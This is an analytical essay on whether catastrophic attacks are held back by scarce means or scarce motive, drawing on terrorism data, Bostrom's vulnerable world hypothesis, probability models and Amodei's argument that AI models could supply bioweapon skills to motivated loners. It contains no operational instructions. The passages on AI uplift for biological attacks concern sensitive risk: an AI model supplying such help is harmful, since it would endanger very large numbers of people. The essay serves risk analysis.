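# Does wider access to offensive capabilities make catastrophic misuse more likely, or is motive the limit?

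## Two explanations for the rarity of catastrophic attacks

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of any capability, such as a weapon, pathogen or computer program, to kill thousands of people or do comparable damage. It is very rare. The *2026 Global Terrorism Index Briefing* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026) reports that terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, fewer than two per attack. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed a global database in which the next deadliest event killed about a sixth as many. Some later attacks have been deadlier than that second event, including Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, but attacks that kill thousands are still exceptional.

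Knowledge of how to do harm is much more common than catastrophic attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that US universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Libraries have held information on the chemistry of explosives and poisons for generations. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that anyone thinking about terrorism should start by asking why there is so little of it.

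One explanation is that more people want a catastrophe than can cause one. A person with a grievance can buy a knife or drive a car into a crowd, but killing thousands usually takes a long series of difficult steps that require skill, money, helpers or patience, which angry people seldom have. This view requires only that some of the world's eight billion people want to commit mass murder and that difficulty has stopped them so far. On this view, making the steps easier would remove an accidental protection that nobody maintains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts this worry in general form with his hypothesis that some future technology could let ordinary people destroy civilization.

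The rival explanation is that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Violent people mostly want something in particular, such as revenge on an employer or a state of their own, and killing thousands of strangers would not get it for them. Plenty of people could already do far more harm than they do. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article the two wrote together, the psychologist Pinker took this side against the astronomer Rees. Supporters of this explanation can grant that a better tool helps the rare person who does want mass death. They claim that when a tool reaches a million more people, almost none of them would ever use it that way.

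### Means, motive and opportunity

Offensive capability is the knowledge, tools, materials and skill needed to cause serious harm deliberately. Means are what an attacker needs to succeed, as opposed to what the attacker wants. Motive is wanting an outcome enough to spend effort on it and accept its risks, so merely fantasizing about destruction does not count. Opportunity is access to the target at a time when the attack could work. A locked door can remove opportunity without changing the attacker's skill or wishes. An able actor is a person or group that could carry out a given attack, whether or not it wants to.

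The two explanations overlap because the definition of motive includes effort. Someone may want an outcome enough to work on it for a weekend but not for two years. A tool that shortens the work from two years to a weekend gives that person the means, and it also turns a wish that was too weak to matter into a motive.

The two sides disagree about which factor is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose loosening would change the outcome when loosening the others would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a country of 50 million people, 100 want mass death and 5,000 are able to cause it. If wanting and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people who have both is 100 × 5,000 ÷ 50,000,000, or 0.01. Ten times as many able people would raise that to 0.1, and so would ten times as many willing people, so neither factor is the binding constraint in this range. If everyone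 were able, the number would reach 100, and only an increase in the number of willing people could raise it further.

The danger also depends heavily on who gains the ability. Suppose the 5,000 are all settled professionals and none of the 100 is among them. Training 50,000 more such professionals would add nothing to the danger, but a tool that the 100 could use would add a lot. Someone who holds the motive explanation must argue either that the true figure is far below 100, or that most of the 100 would not carry out an attack even if they had the means.

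### Capability times intent

Security analysts have long worked with a compressed version of this reasoning, the rule that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer on threat perception and the arms race. Singer's own version was:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

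Singer was writing about disarmament between the Cold War blocs. Because the two terms multiply, the product is zero if either one is zero, so a state could stop alarming its rival by giving up either its weapons or its hostile purposes. Singer proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat instead ended when the Soviet Union fell and the intent disappeared with it. Greenhough puts the resulting threat at zero, which is too low, since thousands of warheads outlived the Soviet Union, but the danger did fall sharply while the means stayed largely in place.

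The popular version of the rule drops the words "perception" and "estimated" from Singer's original. His formula describes how one government judges the threat from another, not how often attacks happen. A government can count a rival's missiles and read its leaders' speeches. Nobody can assess an unknown person with a grudge this way, and analysts who cannot measure intent may treat it as fixed and watch only capability.

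The US Department of Homeland Security follows this rule in its official risk lexicon, where an adversary may have the intent to do harm without the capability, whereas a threat has both (DHS, 2010). Under its entry for deterrents, DHS also notes that fences, patrols and checkpoints can lower an adversary's confidence of success, and that the adversary may then drop the plan. People's intentions therefore depend partly on what they can do, which makes it harder to justify multiplying intent and capability as independent quantities. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* adds a further term, access to the chosen target, which is equivalent to opportunity.

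### Four kinds of attacker

The balance between means and motive may differ among potential attackers. States are clearly limited by motive, in the broad sense that includes unwillingness to accept the risks. Several governments could kill millions of people this week, but they refrain because they see no gain in it or because they fear retaliation.

Criminals who work for profit are often capable too, especially in computing, but a catastrophe would hurt their profits. They can't collect ransom from dead victims, and killing thousands of people would provoke a response that no gang could survive. The main worry with this group is that they might do more damage than they intend.

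Terrorist groups are harder to classify, because they can have money and a division of labour but also have supporters to keep and aims to advance. Even Rees, who fears biological attack more than most, accepts that groups with specific aims will hesitate to release a pathogen, because nobody can predict how far it will spread. RAND describes large, geographically concentrated groups as having both the intent and the capability for very harmful attacks, and scattered individuals and cells as having better access to targets but less capability and commitment. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment, summarizes a study that is hard to reconcile with RAND's view. The study covered nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008. As groups grew and gained experience, they attacked more often, but their attacks did not become deadlier, and a large event was as likely to come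 from a small organization as from a big one. If size and practice do not make attacks deadlier, then a shortage of members and practice is probably not what kept most attacks small. This gives the motive explanation only limited support, because skill with conventional weapons is weak evidence of whether a group could have made something much worse.

The means explanation looks most natural for lone actors, people who plan and carry out an attack without belonging to an organized group. They committed 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West since 2021, according to Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge* (2026). They lack a group's money and specialists, but they also have no comrades to dissuade them and no supporters to alienate. If a new tool could do the work of those specialists, it would change lone actors' prospects the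 most. Their record of killing a few people at a time does not establish whether many of them want to kill thousands.

### Ordinary and catastrophic harm

Most of what researchers know about violence concerns ordinary harm, such as shootings, bombings with a few victims, poisonings within a family, theft and extortion. These are common enough that researchers can measure what happens when a weapon becomes easier or harder to get. Catastrophic attacks are too rare for that, and findings about ordinary harm may not apply to them.

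How far we can generalize from small attacks to large ones depends on whether the same process produces both. Using statistical models of the sizes of large attacks and no theory of their causes, Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance that the world would see at least one attack as large as September 11 between 1968 and the time of their study. Someone who knew only the sizes of the other attacks could therefore have given September 11 a real chance of happening, though it would still have been surprising. But small and large attacks could have quite different causes and still fall on a smooth curve of sizes, and the paper treats it as an open question whether the same processes generate both. The curve also includes no data on attacks that would kill a million people.

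Proof that easy access to guns raises the number of murders would show that a lack of means can limit quick, small-scale violence, but not that it limits catastrophic attacks. A man who shoots his wife is not trying to kill thousands. A gun also leaves very few steps between the wish and the act, so access to one can matter enormously to a person acting on impulse, while a project that takes months has time to fail and gives its author time to lose interest. Reassuring evidence also calls for caution. If a harmful tool spreads and no catastrophe follows, the reason may be that the tool could never have caused one.

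### From Joy and Rees to AI

The fear that technology would give individuals the power of states took its modern form in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. Joy (2000) argued that the weapons of the twentieth century needed rare materials, protected information or large facilities, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". His alarm was partly personal. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had gravely injured a friend of Joy's with one of the bombs he sent over 17 years, and Joy felt that he could have been the next target. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not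 a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. On this reading, which is the means explanation, Kaczynski had the motive for a catastrophic attack but lacked the right training.

In the 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving another hundred years. Its central claim, according to a review in The Spectator (2003), was that the new dangers might come less from governments, even rogue ones, than from individuals or small groups with advanced technology. Rees told the journalist Stefania Maurizi in an interview that only great powers could afford nuclear arsenals, whereas biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment.

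Rees also bet that an act of "bioterror or bioerror" beginning by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties within six months. In *Wuhan wager*, Ridley quotes Rees's reasoning that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and his fear of "individual weirdos" with the mentality of virus-writers as much as organized terrorists. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400. One of Pinker's arguments, as Rees reports it in their joint article, was that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that multiplying by the fraction with the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug leaves fewer still. This is roughly Singer's multiplication, and it makes Pinker's case depend partly on means. If a tool supplied the knowledge, that fraction would grow and only the scarcity of motive would limit attacks.

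Covid-19 then led to a dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The two men put off settling, and agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 judged a laboratory origin more likely than not by the end of 2024. That December, Pinker (2024) wrote to *The Spectator* as the likely winner, and conceded that winning would not resolve the scientific question. It would not have resolved the question of motive either. The "bioerror" half of the wager has no bearing on motive, because a laboratory accident involves no wish to kill. No bioterror attack on that scale took place, but this supports Pinker's view of human motives only if Rees was right that capability would spread to thousands or millions of people. If the capability stayed rare, the means explanation would predict no such attack up to 2020.

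AI has reopened the argument. Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough, but applying it may have required skill that AI models might now supply. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he quotes Joy's warning.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Catastrophic attacks would be rare under either explanation, so their rarity alone does not show which is correct. Evidence for the means explanation would include cases in which people tried hard to kill thousands and failed because they lacked skill or materials. Stronger evidence would be a rise in harm after a tool became easier to use, while the number of people who wished to do harm stayed about the same, or a fall in harm when a tool became scarce. If a tool became scarce, researchers would have to check for substitution, meaning a switch to another weapon,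 method or target. If attackers who lose one weapon switch to another and kill as many people as before, access to the first weapon was not what limited them.

The motive explanation would be stronger if many capable actors never attacked over many years, if attackers left a deadlier method within their reach unused, or if a dangerous tool spread widely and harm did not increase. The last kind of evidence is the easiest to misread, because harm can also stay flat when some other difficult step remains or when defenders improve at the same pace. Rees and Pinker's joint article mentions other things that derail complex plots, including mishaps, defection and surveillance. A plot that the police break up shows that somebody had the motive, but not whether the means would have been sufficient.

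The evidence also differs by field, and it is weakest for biological attacks, which have the most potential to kill. Batalis told Transformer that investigators have a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks to study, but that there have been so few biological attacks that it is hard to say whether the real barrier is knowledge or something else.

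## The argument from large numbers

One argument for the means explanation relies on population size rather than on the record of past attacks. People differ so much that, for almost any outcome, however cruel or self-defeating, a large enough population will include someone who wants it. If so, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe matters a great deal, even if nearly all of them never would. The best-known version is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

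### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of the atomic bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Bostrom then looks for a way to prevent the destruction and doesn't find a good one. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If President Roosevelt had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, but probably only after a few cities had been destroyed. Bostrom expects that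 extortionists, nihilists, people seeking revenge and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many more. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, without electricity or glass.

This story changes only the physics, not the people. Anyone who finds it believable therefore accepts that the difficulty of building nuclear bombs, and not just goodwill, has kept cities safe from private nuclear attacks. That is hard to deny, and supporters of the motive explanation can accept it. The dispute is over whether any real technology comes close to being that easy and that destructive.

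Bostrom calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it is "so destructive and so easy to use" that the apocalyptic residual, his name for the actors who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it, would make devastation extremely likely. He assumes a world much like the present one, in which police cannot watch everybody, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people, so a technology could let someone kill thousands and still fall far short of Type-1.

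Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups. If it were, lone attackers should be getting deadlier, and researchers can check whether they are.

### Ease against destructiveness

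A technology can count as a Type-1 vulnerability without being very easy to use if one use does enough damage. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people working for a year can build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably survive this, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team working for a year can produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a release at a single place. Here he expects civilization to end within a few years. The effort is the same in both scenarios, but a great many teams would have to succeed with bombs to cause the collapse that one team could cause with the biological agent.

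More people would also be willing to use an easy nuke than to release the agent in "bio-doom". Someone might destroy a city to extort money or settle a grudge, without wanting civilization to end. In the easy-nuke scenario, civilization falls because hundreds of people commit separate crimes for fairly ordinary reasons like these. Releasing the agent in "bio-doom" makes sense only to someone who accepts the deaths of billions, probably including everyone they know.

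Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that such a weapon would defeat the aims of most terrorists. Torres worries instead about believers who think the world must end to be saved, ecoterrorists who want humanity gone for the sake of the biosphere, people who want to end all suffering by ending all life, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many as possible before they die. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global war and causing extinction, and notes that many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal. A more destructive weapon needs fewer successful users, but it therefore probably attracts fewer too, and there is no general reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other.

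Bostrom argues that hundreds of individuals would each use an easy nuke, and that this "almost follows from the law of large numbers". Under that law, the share of people with some trait in a large population will be close to the underlying probability. The law doesn't determine that probability, which Bostrom supplies separately as a plausible assumption. At one point he suggests that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today. If the true figure were one in a trillion, the chance that nobody on Earth qualified would be better than 99 percent. Bostrom appeals to the diversity of human character, and adds that the first attack would put the idea into everyone's head. Both points are reasonable, but they can't establish whether the figure is one in a million or one in a billion.

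### From a tiny probability to a waiting time

A simple model shows how much depends on that number. Let E be the number of people or groups able to cause a catastrophe, and let P be the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. Each refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If they all decide independently, the probability that all of them refrain for y years is:

Survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

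Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, the point by which a catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened. When P is small, the answer is very nearly:

Median survival ≈ 0.7 ÷ (E × P)

The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. E × P is the expected number of attacks per year, and when P is small, the chance of at least one attack depends only on this product. A thousand people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking in a given year are about as dangerous as a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance.

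The next example, again with invented numbers, compares two worlds. In one, only 10,000 experts can cause a catastrophe. In the other, a new tool has given that ability to 10 million ordinary users, who are on average a tenth as inclined as the experts to use it.

| | Experts | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Able people (E) | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Yearly probability for each (P) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
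| Expected attacks per year | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Median survival | about 700 years | about 7 years |
| Chance of at least one attack in ten years | 1% | 63% |

The risk rises a hundredfold because there are a thousand times as many users as experts, although the average user is ten times less inclined to attack. For the users as a group to be no more dangerous than the experts, each would have to be a thousand times less inclined to attack, at one in 10 billion a year. Almost nobody in either group would attack, whether users are ten or a thousand times less inclined than experts, so we cannot use that fact to tell which case we would be in.

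The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Torres imagines that 500 people in a world of 10 billion have access to a "doomsday button", and that each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The probability of doom within the decade is then 99 percent, even if nobody has a murderous motive. But this result depends on a rather high accident rate. If each person's chance of a mistake were one in a million per decade, the probability of doom would be only 0.05 percent.

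In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, the mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013) proposed this kind of reasoning to explain why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent aliens. On his account, every species that reaches space learns almost immediately to engineer its own genetics, and then some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. The formula allows for this, because with any fixed P above zero the chance of survival approaches zero over time. But extinction could take seven years or seven million. The lack of any sign of aliens also has many other possible explanations, so it is poor evidence that P is large.

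### Three assumptions and an uncertain P

In the model, every attempt succeeds. If the experts always succeed but only one in a hundred users does, the users' expected attacks fall from 0.1 to 0.001 a year and the difference between the groups disappears. That success rate is plausible for a long project, since someone with a 40 percent chance at each of five stages will finish about one time in a hundred. More realistic models therefore treat the stages separately, as GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does with six parameters. A tool can raise the risk by improving the odds of people who would have tried anyway, or by bringing in people who would otherwise have had no chance. Amodei wrote that AI models might, as of mid-2025, be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas of biology. That alone would double or triple the expected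 number of attacks. The hundredfold rise in the example comes from the much larger number of people.

The argument from large numbers also assumes that people decide independently, but killers copy one another. Amodei observes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings then became more common, with no technological change to explain the shift. If people copied a first biological attack, later ones would come in a cluster. The first attack would also bring a severe government response, which might make the next one harder.

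The third assumption is that P stays constant. Motives change with politics and fashion, and the number of people able to carry out the attack can change too. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, since a defence may arrive that makes the attack much less harmful. If that defence took ten years to arrive, there would be a 37 percent chance that the users in the example caused no catastrophe before then.

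The model also assumes that everyone has the same P. Letting P vary between people while keeping the average the same makes survival less likely. If two people each have a 50 percent chance of attacking, the chance that both refrain is 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). If one has a 90 percent chance and the other 10 percent, the average is unchanged, but the chance that both refrain falls to 9 percent (0.1 × 0.9). The same holds for larger groups, because the product of several numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. With probabilities as small as those in the table, the effect is negligible unless a few people are almost certain to attack.

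Not knowing P has the opposite effect, and a much bigger one. Suppose that the 10 million users all have a yearly P of either one in 50 million or zero, and that we think the two equally likely. Our average estimate is still one in 100 million. But the chance of getting through ten years without an attack is about 14 percent if P is the higher figure and 100 percent if it is zero, which averages to 57 percent. When we were certain that P was one in 100 million, it was 37 percent. Over a century, the chance is 50 percent if we are uncertain about P in this way, and about one in 22,000 if we are certain. The expected number of attacks is the same in both calculations, but under uncertainty they all occur in the case where P is one in 50 million. A forecast of near-certain catastrophe based on a single best guess at P is therefore overconfident.

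Given this kind of uncertainty, years without an attack are also evidence about P. After ten such years, the probability that P is zero would rise from 50 to 88 percent, provided that the 10 million were able to attack throughout.

### When one factor is the binding constraint

The expected number of successful attacks per year is the number of people able to attempt one, times the yearly probability that each does, times the probability that an attempt succeeds. Doubling any of these factors doubles the result, so, as in the invented country of 50 million people, no single factor is the limit.

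That changes when one factor is zero. Motive is the limit if nobody wants mass death, and means are the limit if the task includes a step that only a government can complete. Nuclear weapons roughly fit the second case, since Bostrom knows of no non-state actor thought to have possessed one.

The danger can also rise suddenly when a step that nobody could complete becomes possible. If new tools make nine of a weapon's ten steps trivial but nobody can complete the tenth, harm stays at zero. Once a tool for the tenth step arrives, the improvements in the other nine all take effect at once.

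Where no factor is zero, it is more useful to ask which is likely to change, and by how much. A company can put new software in the hands of ten million people within weeks. The desire to kill probably won't become a thousand times more common, and nobody knows how to make it a thousand times rarer. Access to means therefore has some practical importance even if motive is what keeps the risk low today, but how much depends on whether the software gives people a real ability or just a sense of having one.

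Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, which seems to show that motive matters very little, whereas halving P in the model halves the expected attacks. The figures are compatible because Bostrom has in mind a technology that many willing people can already use, and is unsure how many of them it would take to devastate civilization. He suggests spreading that estimate evenly on a logarithmic scale. If 10,000 people would use the technology and the number needed is between 1 and 10,000, it is then as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Cutting the 10,000 to 5,000 saves civilization only if the number needed is above 5,000, which has a probability of log₁₀(2) ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percent.

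By the same reasoning, halving the number of able people would help just as little, so Bostrom's estimate does not show that motive matters less than means. Halving either factor does little once thousands of people are both willing and able, but it removes about half the danger when the expected number of attacks is far below one. Bostrom thinks that screening people's motives could help in the early years of a dangerous technology, when only the staff of certain laboratories can use it.

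### Who gains the ability

The users in the table were less inclined to attack than the experts. Amodei's essay, published in January 2026, gives a reason to expect the reverse. He argues that someone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would need pure malice, intense grievance or instability to want mass murder. The disturbed loner who does want it usually lacks the skill or discipline. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated.

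Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation. He compares AI's help to technical support, with a patient expert helping an untrained customer fix a complicated computer problem, but over weeks or months. The loner would gain the abilities of a doctoral virologist without the years of study and work that tend to filter out people like him. According to Transformer, the typical mass shooter in the United States is a lone white man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or access to resources.

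One of the best arguments for the motive explanation is that many thousands of trained biologists have never attacked anybody. That argument is much weaker if Amodei is right that ability and motive are negatively correlated, because biologists would then be unusually unlikely to want mass murder, and their record would be a poor guide to what the general public would do with the same ability. Suppose that one in a million members of the public would attack each year if they had the ability, ten times the rate for the experts in the table. Giving it to ten million of them would then be expected to result in ten attacks a year. But the negative correlation is an empirical claim, and if capable people turn out to be about as willing to attack as anyone else, the biologists' record is strong evidence for the motive explanation.

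Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is some evidence against the claim that skilled people are less likely to want to attack. Amodei replies that we would see this pattern if attacks required a lot of skill. Suppose a country has 1 million skilled people, one of whom is willing to attack, and 99 million unskilled people, 495 of whom are willing. The unskilled are five times as likely to be willing, but if only skilled people can succeed, a study of successful attacks alone would miss all 495. A new tool that replaced the missing skill would make them dangerous.

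The reply is sound, but only for attacks that require skill. If educated people are also common among terrorists who stabbed someone or whose attacks failed, a high skill threshold cannot be the reason. Amodei points to school shootings as a crime that takes little ability and that motivated people without much ability commit. These shootings show that such people exist, but not that many of them would want to kill a million people.

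Amodei applies this argument to small actors in particular. He worries most about states and other large organizations seizing power, because that requires more strength than everyone else has. But destruction can take very little strength if attacking is much easier than defending, and the defender then has to stop the most numerous potential attackers, who are likely to be small.

### Whether they would use it

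Amodei also describes what he calls the best objection to his view, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise. The objection is that even if AI models could help people kill on a huge scale, those people might not use them that way. Most individual attackers are disturbed and do not base their choices on what would kill the most people. A biological weapon might infect its maker, cannot easily single out the people he hates, and does not suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. Making one might also take months even with directions from an AI model, and most disturbed people may not have that much patience.

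In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the objection as "People Don't Do Things". He accepts much of it, agreeing that people who seriously try to cause mass death are rare and mostly bad at it, since otherwise the world would already look very different. The objection also gives reasons why P might be far lower for biological attacks than for shootings, even among people who have already decided to kill.

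Amodei replies that the reluctance of disturbed people is "very flimsy protection", because their motives can change for any reason or none. He notes that attackers have already used AI models in other kinds of attack. Ideologically motivated terrorists are often patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He thinks somebody will sooner or later want to kill as many people as possible, and would have reason to choose biological weapons. Future weapons might select victims by ancestry, which would remove one reason for reluctance and add a new motive. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But across millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties that could reach the millions.

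The point about patient terrorists is the strongest of these because it concerns people who are known to spend years on a plot, rather than impulsive loners. But such people usually belong to organizations, which can recruit biologists, so AI might add less to an organization's abilities than to a loner's. There may be few people who are patient, want mass death and lack skilled helpers.

Amodei also writes that the motive "only has to materialize once". This is the argument from large numbers again, and its strength depends on how often the motive is likely to appear. A motive that appears once in seven years would be an emergency, while one that appears once in 70,000 years would hardly matter. The shifting fashions in murder support the idea that violent people will ignore a deadlier method while it is out of fashion, but they also suggest that this could change quickly and without warning.

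Mowshowitz adds that the harm from such attacks follows a power law, meaning a few events are vastly larger than the rest. The first successful attack could therefore be catastrophic, with no moderate ones before it for society to learn from. He also notes that people relax more each time nothing happens. These points are a good reason to take precautions before the evidence is complete, but they don't make the first success more likely.

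The patience objection may not last, because the more work an AI agent does, the less patience its user needs. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Transformer that he expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents, which would then call on a range of specialized biological tools. Some people also seem to be trying already. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked bad actors from research that could have led to biological weapons. This is some evidence against the idea that nobody would bother, though such research falls well short of a settled plan to kill thousands.

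### Premises that need evidence

The arithmetic is not in dispute, so the argument depends on its premises. One is that AI and other tools enable their users to complete an attack, not just to learn more about it. Another is that the people who gain this ability are at least as willing to use it as those who had it before, or close enough that their greater numbers still matter. The argument also assumes that willing people will choose the new weapon over the guns, knives and cars they already have.

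The size of P is the hardest premise to test. To keep the chance of an attack below 1 percent per decade when 10 million people are able to carry one out, P has to stay below about one in 10 billion a year. If all 8 billion people were able, it would have to stay below one in 8 trillion. No survey could measure a rate that low, and the few people willing to attack would have good reason to lie. Evidence about P has to come from people's behaviour, both who has tried to kill on this scale and what others did when they had the chance.

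## How many people want mass death, and whether they are the capable ones

Terrorists are the obvious people to study first, since they already kill strangers for a cause. In 1975, RAND analyst Brian Jenkins told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). A group that seizes an embassy usually wants a government to free prisoners or give up territory. Violence draws attention to its demands, but beyond some point extra deaths bring no more attention and start to drive away supporters. Jenkins likewise thought that a nuclear explosion, or mass killing with chemical or biological weapons, would not serve most groups' purposes (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

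After September 11, in *The New Age of Terrorism*, Jenkins revised the claim. Terrorists had once held back partly out of conscience, he wrote, and partly to keep their groups together and avoid a crackdown. Those limits gave way because squeamish members dropped out of long, brutal conflicts, small attacks no longer made headlines, and religious and ethnic hatred displaced political programmes. The worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. Many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead".

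None of these causes is a new weapon, so the escalation mostly reflects changing motives. It stopped after 2001. Another tenfold increase would have meant an attack that killed tens of thousands, but no attack since then has killed as many people as September 11. Motives may have stopped becoming more extreme, or terrorists may have reached the limit of what they could do with ordinary means, and the death tolls are compatible with either explanation.

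### Why terrorists persist when terrorism fails

Killing civilians seldom gets terrorists what they demand. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. They achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7 percent. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers systematically failed, whatever their demands, and Abrahms concluded that the tactic itself caused the failures. Weak groups may also be the ones that choose civilian targets, which would explain some of the pattern. A later count of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 also found a low success rate, with 4 percent obtaining their strategic demands.

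The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes that count in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* and asks why anyone persists with a method that fails so reliably. Drawing on Abrahms, Gwern adds that terrorist groups reject generous compromises, change their demands, fight rivals who share their platform, and refuse to disband once a government has settled their grievances, none of which makes sense for people pursuing a political goal. Gwern argues that people join for friendship and status, based partly on a study by the psychologist Ariel Merari, whose team interviewed the families of 32 of 34 suicide bombers in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The bombers were ordinary in education, income and personality. Recruiters had placed them in cells of three to six people, whose members pledged to one another that they would die.

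In a companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern argues that killing is not what most terrorists care about, because their attacks kill so few people. Only about 35 percent of the attacks in one large database injured anybody. That figure could also reflect incompetence, which Gwern documents at length, or attacks on property by groups that gave warnings. Low death tolls support Gwern's conclusion only if the attackers could easily have killed more people and knew it.

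Jenkins's early view and Gwern's are both reassuring, but their reasons conflict. Jenkins thought terrorists held back because they correctly judged that a massacre would hurt their cause. If Abrahms and Gwern are right, terrorists judge such things badly. A group that has killed civilians for decades without result may not realize that killing 100,000 would be even worse for its cause. The protection in Gwern's account is that someone who joined for companionship probably won't spend two years on tedious technical work. A tool that did the tedious part would weaken that protection. It also fails when mass killing becomes the project that holds the friends together, as it did for some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

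### How few people join

For decades Islamist militants have told Muslims that fighting is a personal duty, and have complained bitterly that few respond. In *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman (2011) calculated that global Islamist terrorist groups had recruited fewer than one in 15,000 Muslims over the previous 25 years, and fewer than one in 100,000 since September 11. Fewer than 200 Muslim Americans had been involved in violent plots in the decade after the attacks, most of them overseas. US officials testified that al-Qaeda used 19 hijackers on September 11 because it could not find more in time.

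Kurzman gives several reasons why so few Muslims join global terrorist groups. Most Muslims oppose attacks on civilians, and much of the apparent support for terrorism is a kind of fashion, like wearing a Che Guevara shirt. Local movements such as the Afghan Taliban also compete with global groups for recruits. Opinion polls are therefore almost useless for predicting who will act. Kurzman supposes, for the sake of argument, that 10 percent of the world's Muslims approved of terrorism. Even then, fewer than one in 10,000 of those who approved joined a global group after September 11.

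Police work can explain only part of why so few people joined, because officers can't have arrested the millions who might have joined but didn't. Kurzman's count is good evidence that very few people will risk their lives in a distant ideological war, even when leaders they admire call on them to. The rate is much higher where people are fighting over their own territory. Kurzman reports that the military wing of Hamas had grown to about one in 100 residents of Gaza, a thousand times his global figure.

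These rates are still too high to make a widely available weapon safe. If 10 million people had the means to kill thousands, and one in 100,000 of them joined a violent movement over a decade, that would be 100 recruits. The risk of a catastrophe in that decade would stay below 1 percent only if no more than about one in 10,000 recruits were willing to use those means. Most recruits want to fight soldiers or defend a homeland, so the share may be that small, but recruitment figures don't measure it.

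### Who would press the button

Political failure deters only people with political aims. Abrahms (2013) grants that if terrorists want only to harm civilians and spread fear, terrorism works every time. Most terrorists have further goals. The security researcher Zachary Kallenborn says they "have constituencies and things they want to achieve" in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023).

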